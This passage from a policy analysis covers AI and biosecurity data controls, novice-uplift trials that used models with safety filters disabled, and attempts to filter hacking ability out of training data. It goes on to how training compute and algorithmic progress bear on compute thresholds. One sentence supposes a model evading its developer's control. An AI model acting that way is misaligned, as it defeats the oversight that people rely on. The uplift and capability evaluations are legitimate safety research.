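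Excluding viral sequences from training data limits only the model in question, because the sequences remain in public databases and other developers set their own rules. *Protein Set Transformer*, for instance, describes a model trained on viruses. Its developers judged the risk to be low themselves, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans, and they may well be right.

### Restricting the data before publication

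Controlling the data itself would not depend on each developer's choices. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on rules for early genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) then proposed a scheme in *Science*, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) set out the technical side. The scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it.

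| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a log of who uses what |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
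| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening of users in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. OpenSAFELY, in England, already handles patient records this way. For the most hazardous data, the rules would also stop users from taking away the weights of a model trained there. But existing environments weren't built for large training runs and would need many more chips.

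Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write the rules, with fixed deadlines for decisions, a right of appeal, and the same duties for private companies as for publicly funded laboratories. The restrictions would apply to about 1% of biological data, according to an estimate in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with a co-author of the proposal.

The controls would also apply only to new data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) emphasises, nobody can recall data once it is on the open web. They would not limit what a model can learn from today's public databases. Their value depends on how much future models will need measurements that laboratories have yet to make. Bloomfield and colleagues assume they will need many, because a virus's genome alone is a poor guide to how it behaves in a living body. They acknowledge that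 some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the controls will restrict measurements that models no longer need.

Open-science critics worry most about outbreaks. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the scheme to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were measuring how it binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were designing vaccines with such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. The proposal lifts restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 a committee would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious this one would be. An automatic exemption for newly discovered pathogens would avoid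 the delay, but it would also exempt some of the most sensitive data.

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that public health systems rely on open data, and that nobody yet knows whether data controls could cover only human pathogens or would have to cover much more. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, describes the US government's biological data as fragmented and ungoverned, with each agency using its own incompatible agreements. A laboratory in a country without such controls could also publish the same measurements openly.

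### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Controls on data limit what a model knows, so how much they reduce the danger depends on how far a lack of knowledge was holding people back. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Half could use the internet without AI, while the other half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off.

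Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

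So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. On the other hand, the volunteers were given a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, which an attacker would have serious difficulty obtaining.

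AI helped novices much more with computer-based problems than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to experts. The contrast suggests that the laboratory volunteers were held back more by a lack of manual skill and practical judgement than by missing facts. If so, removing facts from a chatbot would make only a modest difference to a complete beginner. It could matter more for a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills and may lack only a particular piece of knowledge. Biological models like Evo 2, which the laboratory trial did not test, are also mostly tools for trained biologists.

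### Attack code and ordinary code

A model can write a cyberattack, run it on a test system and correct it without a laboratory, so there are fewer practical obstacles between knowing how to attack and doing it than there are in biology. Data controls would therefore be more useful against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, if they worked.

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried a data control on its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that this came amid growing concern that autonomous AI could speed up hacking. The previous model, Kimi K3, had safeguards, but they did not block requests for help with attacks when British and American government institutes tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3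 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The removal had a small effect. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, it lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the 33% scored by Kimi K3, the model it replaced. The removal reduced the gain over Kimi K3 from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. However, scores near the top of a test can understate a difference, and the model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks.

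This is probably partly because hacking draws on the same skills as other programming. To find and exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it actually does, try something, and revise it when it fails, as a good coding agent does when it fixes a bug. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises "major advances in coding" in the same model whose hacking ability the company was trying to reduce. Removing much more of that ability might have meant losing some of the coding ability that customers were paying for.

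The timing of the removal may also matter. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) concludes from the model's size that it has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included much more RL across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, Moonshot removed the attack material after pretraining had taught the base model a good deal about computer security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. A filter on pretraining data might therefore work better than Moonshot's did, but no one has published an equivalent experiment for hacking. Still, if the base was unchanged, most of the rise from 33% came from post-training, which suggests that practice at general tasks mattered more than attack examples.

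Data about cyberattacks isn't scarce. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes how a security laboratory at the Chinese company Alibaba generates cybersecurity training data in bulk for its own model. Defenders also need such data and publish a lot of it. Restricting it would hinder them, while attackers could easily generate a substitute.

### Where a data lever fits

Controlling data works best when an ability depends on facts that are hard to discover, known to few people and not yet published. Some future biological data meets all three conditions, above all measurements of what makes a virus more dangerous to humans. Measurements that only a few specialised laboratories can make are much easier to control than web text, at least until someone posts them online. Controlling them may also do more than limiting training compute. The larger Evo 2 model took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train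 by the 6ND rule, less than half a per cent of Grok 4's total, so a limit aimed at the largest language models would not cover it.

Filtering training data can keep already public biological knowledge out of a language model, even after a fair amount of tampering, with little downside. It is worth doing when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, because other safeguards are easy to remove. It can't stop another developer from training on the same text.

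Filtering training data is poorly suited to limiting cyberattack capabilities, because general programming ability supplies most of what the model needs and software can check the rest. It looks even less suited to preventing a model from acting outside human control. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, but not on tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to go along with harmful requests. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. A model that evades its developer would rely on general skills and tendencies of this kind, which can't be removed by filtering out a small set of documents.

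Controls on specialised data would affect the three actors differently. A government or large company can pay for its own experiments to obtain restricted measurements, so controls would delay it and raise its costs. A rival in another country could do the same, or use data that its own laboratories have published. A small group can rarely produce such data, so controls would affect it mainly by limiting the data other developers could use to train the models they release.

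## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Controls on data can keep particular facts out of a model, but regulators also need a way to identify which models deserve attention. Most rules so far use training compute, but the scaling law links compute only to pretraining loss, and regulators care about which tasks a model can do. Enough models now have public test scores for researchers to check directly how well compute predicts performance.

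### Separating compute from everything else

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The researchers looked up each model's parameters and training tokens, calculated its compute with the 6ND rule, and fitted this equation:

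ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b × log10(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Log-odds suit test scores because scores can't exceed 100%, so the same rise in log-odds adds fewer points near that limit. C is training compute, a is a constant, and b is the rise in log-odds when compute grows tenfold. Mertens and colleagues estimate b at 0.79.

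The study is divided into three periods, and the period term is the same for all models released in the same period. It captures improvements in method that the whole field shares. The developer term captures whatever lets one company get more from the same compute than others, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The residual is what remains for a single model, such as the effect of an unusually good fine-tuning run or luck.

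Dividing each of these terms by b and raising 10 to the result converts it to a multiple of compute. The term for the last period is 0.69, and 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5, so a model from that period did as well as a model from the first period with about 7.5 times as much compute. The table shows how such multiples would change the score of a model that otherwise scores 50%.

| Change | Multiple of compute | Added log-odds | 50% becomes |
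|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 10 | 0.79 | 69% |
| Shared progress from the first period to the last | 7.5 | 0.69 | 67% |
| From the 10th to the 90th percentile of efficiency among one developer's models | 41 | 1.27 | 78% |
| From a typical small developer to the most efficient large one | 61 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Growth in the top model's compute over the study | 5,000 | 2.92 | 95% |

In the first row, adding 0.79 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. These become 2.2 to 1, which is a score of 2.2/3.2, or 69%.

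Some of the developer estimates are much more certain than others. The estimates put Nvidia and Microsoft at about 61 times the efficiency of small developers, and DeepSeek at only 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly ten and nine times, but their margins of error are wide enough to include no advantage.

### Why compute explains 32% of the differences but 88% of the top score

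Newer models tend to use more compute, so part of the variation in scores could be attributed to either date or compute. If the factors are added to the equation one at a time, this shared part is attributed to whichever is added first. Mertens and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory. It adds compute, period and developer in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

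By this measure, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Developer and period together explain about 21%, most of it due to the developer, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among models from ten major developers alone, compute's share rises to 45%.

The 88% figure comes from a different calculation. The researchers added up the estimated contributions to the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, and compute accounted for 88% of the total. For Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, compute's share was 77%.

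The two results are compatible because they describe different comparisons, much as age explains little of the variation in height among adults but nearly all of the difference between an adult and a toddler. About 770 of the leaderboard's models descend from only 211 base models. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so fine-tuned versions of one base model have practically the same compute, and compute can't explain why one scores higher than another. The top models of the two periods, by contrast, differ about 5,000-fold in compute on the study's figures, far more than any difference in efficiency.

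The top score rose from 30.2% with Llama 2 70B to 84.6% with GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while model-specific effects subtracted 1.3. By this breakdown, compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size.

The 41-fold spread among one company's models also limits how well compute can rank models of similar size. If the spread follows a bell curve, then between two models from the same developer and period, the one with three times the compute will score higher about 70% of the time, and one with ten times the compute about 87% of the time. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident that a model with a hundred times the compute of another would score higher, but not a model with only two or three times the compute.

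### Checking the frontier result

The 88% depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 slightly below that of Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and b stays the same, compute still contributes 2.2 of the gain of 2.5.

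The value of b is less certain for large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 61%. With this lower value and the lower estimate for GPT-4.5, compute explains about half of the improvement. Some of the drop in b may come from errors in the compute figures, which flatten the fitted line and are probably worst for large closed models.

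The researchers also repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from LifeArchitect.ai, and concluded that compute still dominated. The top model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, with 10^25.8 FLOP. This figure matches the 6ND rule if N includes all 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 18 times less and only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute then contributes about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds, or roughly a quarter. Counting all the parameters probably also explains why DeepSeek, known for cheap training runs, ranks as the least efficient of the ten major developers.

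How well training compute predicts what a model can do seems to depend on the developer. OpenAI reached the top score of the period mainly by spending more compute. DeepSeek, a follower, came close to that score with a modest increase in compute, together with better data, better methods and possibly the outputs of other companies' models.

The developer term is also a poor measure of know-how, because it includes any datasets and teacher models a company could draw on. Nvidia, for example, made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the remainder on 94 billion tokens. The study lists Minitron at 10^21.4 FLOP, which matches the retraining alone. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 300 times as much compute by the 6ND rule. Microsoft likewise trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by larger models. Some of the 61-fold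 advantage therefore comes from compute already used on other models.

Compute also seems to predict narrower skills less well. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, it accounted for 75% of the top score in the first period and 73% in the last. But shared progress was worth 11 times the compute, compared with 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro, and the spread among one developer's models was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold. With that spread, a model with ten times the compute of another from the same developer would outscore it only about 79% of the time. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers deliberately targeted mathematics.

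### A capability score from many tests

A single multiple-choice test is a narrow basis for judging a model, and developers soon reach the top of most tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale. Their method resembles marking students who sat different exams, where enough students took more than one exam to show which were harder. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is:

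score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

In this formula, C_m is the model's capability (not compute), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted C_m, D_b and α_b together to 1,324 scores from 179 models.

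The capability scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, even though the procedure that produced them used no information about compute. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama separates the effect of compute from that of better methods, because each generation shared one training recipe. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold increase in compute matched about eight months of frontier progress. The slope is uncertain, and for the newest generation it was only about 0.28 units.

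On the same scale, compute clearly fails to predict the gap between GPT-4.5, which scores 2.09, and GPT-5, which scores 2.65. At the average Llama slope, GPT-5 would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to score that much higher, but Epoch AI estimates that it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model.

According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and did at least as well as the trend across eight Llama 3 models would predict. More pretraining still worked, but for a time post-training was a more efficient way to improve models.

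The 88% figure excludes ten reasoning models, because Mertens and colleagues had no record of the compute those models spent while answering. With the ten included, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on training compute, though it remained the largest factor. Denain (2025) notes that the trends in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* also exclude many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody had estimated their compute.

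After GPT-4, the leading language models were no longer reliably those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, defended thresholds on the grounds that frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, though it acknowledged that small models sometimes beat larger ones. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs kept growing over the next two and a half years, but most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly beat its rivals. Epoch AI expected the pattern to be temporary, and predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up post-training.

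### Hooker's case against compute as a measure of risk

The best-known critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), came before most of this evidence. Hooker wrote it while she led the AI company Cohere's research lab. She was responding to the EU AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and to a US executive order, since revoked, which set one of 10^26. She found that neither policy justified its choice of number.

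Her main argument is that the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. Better data, fine-tuning, distillation and new network designs all let developers get the same performance from less compute. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the best average score rose from 38.6% to 77.2% in about two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, an older model with 22 times as many parameters. A new model could therefore be dangerous while staying below a threshold that regulators set for earlier models.

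She also doubts that anyone can tell where to set a compute threshold. Performance on actual tasks is much less regular than pretraining loss. Code generation has improved predictably over a ten-billion-fold range of compute, while other abilities have risen erratically or appeared suddenly. Researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models, and policymakers must then extrapolate far beyond the data, where small errors grow.

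Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would leave out part of the risk, because two models trained with the same compute pose different dangers if only one gets safety training. Rules also tend not to specify whether to count all of a model's parameters or only the active ones.

Hooker's examples of small models beating large ones are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare parameter counts rather than training compute. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND rule Falcon used about five times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues found much larger differences in efficiency than that. The two models were also released at different times. Her examples therefore count more against a fixed compute threshold than against using compute to compare models released at the same time.

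One response is to multiply training compute by gains in efficiency. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) considers the resulting measure, effective compute, a highly promising alternative, and also argues that compute and capability thresholds should supplement each other. Correcting for shared progress seems feasible, since a regulator can estimate it from public models. The larger differences between individual models are harder to correct for, because a regulator usually has to test a model to learn that it is 41 times more efficient than another, and the test result is then more useful than the compute figure.

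Hooker would keep compute as at most one of several measures. She proposes that regulators combine these measures into a risk index and examine roughly the top 5–10% of models each year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly calls a model's capabilities a better proxy for risk than its training compute.

### From general ability to hacking and biology

Neither MMLU-Pro nor the combined score measures a dangerous capability. This matters less because dangerous abilities seem to rise largely in step with general ability. Epoch AI compared individual benchmarks with its capability index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, and found a median correlation of 0.90. That figure is high partly because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so general ability is a poor guide to at least some skills.

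Tests of hacking ability show moderate departures from the general trend. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but closer in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months later. Anthropic's Mythos Preview departed further from the trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites an analysis that put it about seven months ahead at developing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a working attack. Its lead in finding the flaws was less clear.

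Training data may account for some of this unevenness. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that, within eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that they did much worse in phases for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering, where an attacker works out how a program functions without its source code.

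Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is harder to judge by its pretraining compute. The company announced it in August 2026 under a title that advertised "emergent cyber capabilities", and said that it had the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Counting only pretraining compute would therefore give the two models the same number. By October, GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and was six to seven months behind the closed frontier (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*).

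A model's hacking ability also depends on how much compute it can use during an attack. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the compute available during the attack, with no sign of levelling off. Two users of the same model can therefore get different results depending on how much compute they can pay for, even though the model's training compute is the same.

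There is less evidence that training compute predicts capability in biology. The US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker points out that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, had already passed it by a factor of six and that several others were within a factor of ten, yet these models did not seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. A user can also put specialised biological data into the prompt of a general model that accepts long inputs, without adding to its training compute.

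Nobody seems to have published an analysis like that of Mertens and colleagues for hacking or biology tests. For now, the argument that compute predicts these abilities takes two steps, from compute to general ability and from general ability to hacking or biology skill, and each step adds error. The argument is most convincing for a developer attempting a far larger training run than anyone before it. It is much weaker for a rival that improves an existing base model, and it hardly applies to a small group, which does no pretraining.

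## How quickly do better algorithms reduce the compute a capability needs?

Hooker's objection to fixed compute thresholds is stronger the faster developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. That rate also determines how soon many others can afford a capability that only a few companies can afford now. Published estimates of the annual reduction in compute range from threefold to sixtyfold, mainly because researchers compare different models and count different things as progress.

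### Two ways of estimating the rate

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their losses on standard collections of text. They then took the scaling law from the first section and let each parameter and each training token count for more as the years passed:

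N' = N × e^(g(Y − Y0)) and D' = D × e^(h(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of a model's release and Y0 is a reference year. N' and D' are the model's effective size and effective data, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods increase them. Because compute is 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. In the version of the formula that predicted best, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. Most later work rounds this factor to three.

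The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, who co-wrote the earlier study, calls that assumption clearly false. It cites a critic who calculated that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the margin of error on the threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64.

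Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a more direct method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached the level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction a year. An average that weighted the levels by Scher's own judgement was 57-fold, which the title rounds up.

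Some of these lines rest on only two models, and the results for single levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Anson Ho gives an example of how misleading such lines can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 240 million, in a year.

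A critic in the comments on Scher's post suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed them and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median as before. The critic withdrew the point but still thought the rates were too high, because later models are more likely to have been tuned for the tests, and reasoning models use less compute in training but more on each answer. One of Scher's examples fits the second objection. A Qwen model from 2025 beat one released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because its answers were much longer. Both agreed that threefold was too low for developers who are catching up.

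### What each rate counts

Scher measured how fast developers catch up with a capability level that somebody has already reached, which is different from how much the leading developer gains from better methods.

| Estimate | Models compared | What it counts | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023, by loss | Pretraining only | About 3-fold |
| Scher | 2023–2025, by benchmark scores | Also post-training and distillation | 16- to 60-fold |
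| Anson Ho's best guess | None directly; a judgement on all the studies | All training, including post-training | About 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Other estimates for pretraining are close to the first row. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

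Distillation raises the catch-up rate because researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the compute, so it looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Scher counts distilled models, arguing that real followers will use whatever models exist. That is reasonable for estimating how quickly a capability spreads, but the resulting rate wouldn't apply if followers had no access to stronger models.

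It is unclear how much of the high rate comes from distillation. In the benchmark study described in the previous section, Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify and still estimated a rate of about sixfold a year. Including those models gave similar results. Developers seldom say whether they distilled a model, so some distilled models probably remained in the sample.

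All these rates also include gains from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of the total, though he thinks changes to network design and training methods have recently begun to matter more. Anson Ho finds this plausible, partly because he finds it hard to believe that design changes account for most of the gain. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. The small experiments by Patel and Han also support Millidge's argument. A government that restricted only algorithms to slow this trend would therefore miss much of what causes it.

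### From 10^26 FLOP to a single machine

Suppose a developer first reaches a dangerous capability with a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, it takes ln(100)/ln(r) years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows the time to reach 10^23 FLOP, roughly what one server with eight H100 chips could do in a year at 40% of their top speed.

| Saving per year | Years to 10^24 FLOP | Years to 10^23 FLOP |
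|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.7 |

If better algorithms reduced the compute needed tenfold rather than the expected threefold, a regulator would have to lower the threshold about twice as fast as planned. The last column is the less reliable of the two because it assumes that reductions found in very large runs are also possible in small ones.

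### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the components of a small modern language model, one at a time, with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate factors gave 21.7, but making all the changes at once gave only 7.9, because their effects partly overlapped. The study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and the tested changes left nearly all of it unexplained.

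Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

The saving grows because the two designs improve with compute at different rates. If the loss above its floor falls as C^(−a) for the old design and as C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a, the saving grows as C^(1 − a/b). If a were three quarters of b, every 10,000-fold increase in compute would make the saving ten times larger. A change that doesn't change the exponent gives the same saving at every scale.

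When the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching to the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else in the reconstruction by a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total reduction over the same years might be only about 20-fold, which is less than the gain from faster chips.

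On this account, much of the seemingly steady stream of discoveries came from using two discoveries at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones, and that a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. They also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large Transformers with a newer design, which uses only part of the network for each token, becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM. The same series stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no progress.

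The evidence is weak for such a strong conclusion. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and according to Anson Ho the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating about 100,000-fold. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments also left out better data and post-training.

These omissions probably explain why small developers have done better than the study suggests. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. From this, Anson Ho calculates that the compute needed fell two- to fivefold a year at a constant, fairly modest scale. The compute a follower needs therefore falls quickly, but perhaps more because of better data and stronger models to learn from than because of better network designs.

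### Wider access and a longer lead

An efficiency gain helps everyone who learns of it, but how it helps depends on how much compute they have. The researchers Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an access effect, where more actors can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where actors with a lot of compute reach new levels. If methods become ten times more efficient, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can train a model that used to take 10^25. A developer with 10^26 FLOP can train one that would have taken 10^27, and may be the first to find out what such a model can do.

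The leader therefore usually encounters a new danger first and has some time before others reach the same level. If the leader's algorithmic gains also grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, its lead in effective compute widens. Whether that lead matters depends on what the extra compute lets the leader do.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out when it stops mattering. They compare a leader, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a developer on a small fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so both have exponentially growing effective compute, but the leader's grows faster. If P(C) is performance at effective compute C, the gap after t years is

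P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0), with b > a > 1

where C0 is the effective compute at the start, and b and a are the yearly growth factors of the leader and the small developer. Fogelson and colleagues assume that P changes smoothly and that more compute never makes it worse.

If P has an upper limit, the gap eventually shrinks toward zero. P never falls as compute grows, so it must settle at some value, and both developers approach that same value because their compute grows without end.

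If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also needs a mild condition that rules out irregular growth.) At the boundary, where P = log log C, the leader's performance after t years is log(t log b + log C0), and the small developer's is the same with a in place of b. As t grows, the difference between them approaches log(log b/log a), a positive constant. If P grows faster than log log C, as the logarithm of compute does, the gap keeps widening.

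Many measures can be converted from one sort to the other. Suppose that the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, that chips give 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year. Then b is 15 and a is 3.9. Suppose also that both developers start with a score of 50% on a test, and that the score responds to compute as Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro.

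| Years | Leader's score | Small developer's score | Gap in points | Small developer's errors for each error by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 87% | 72% | 15 | 2 |
| 5 | 99% | 91% | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.1% | 0.9 | 100 |

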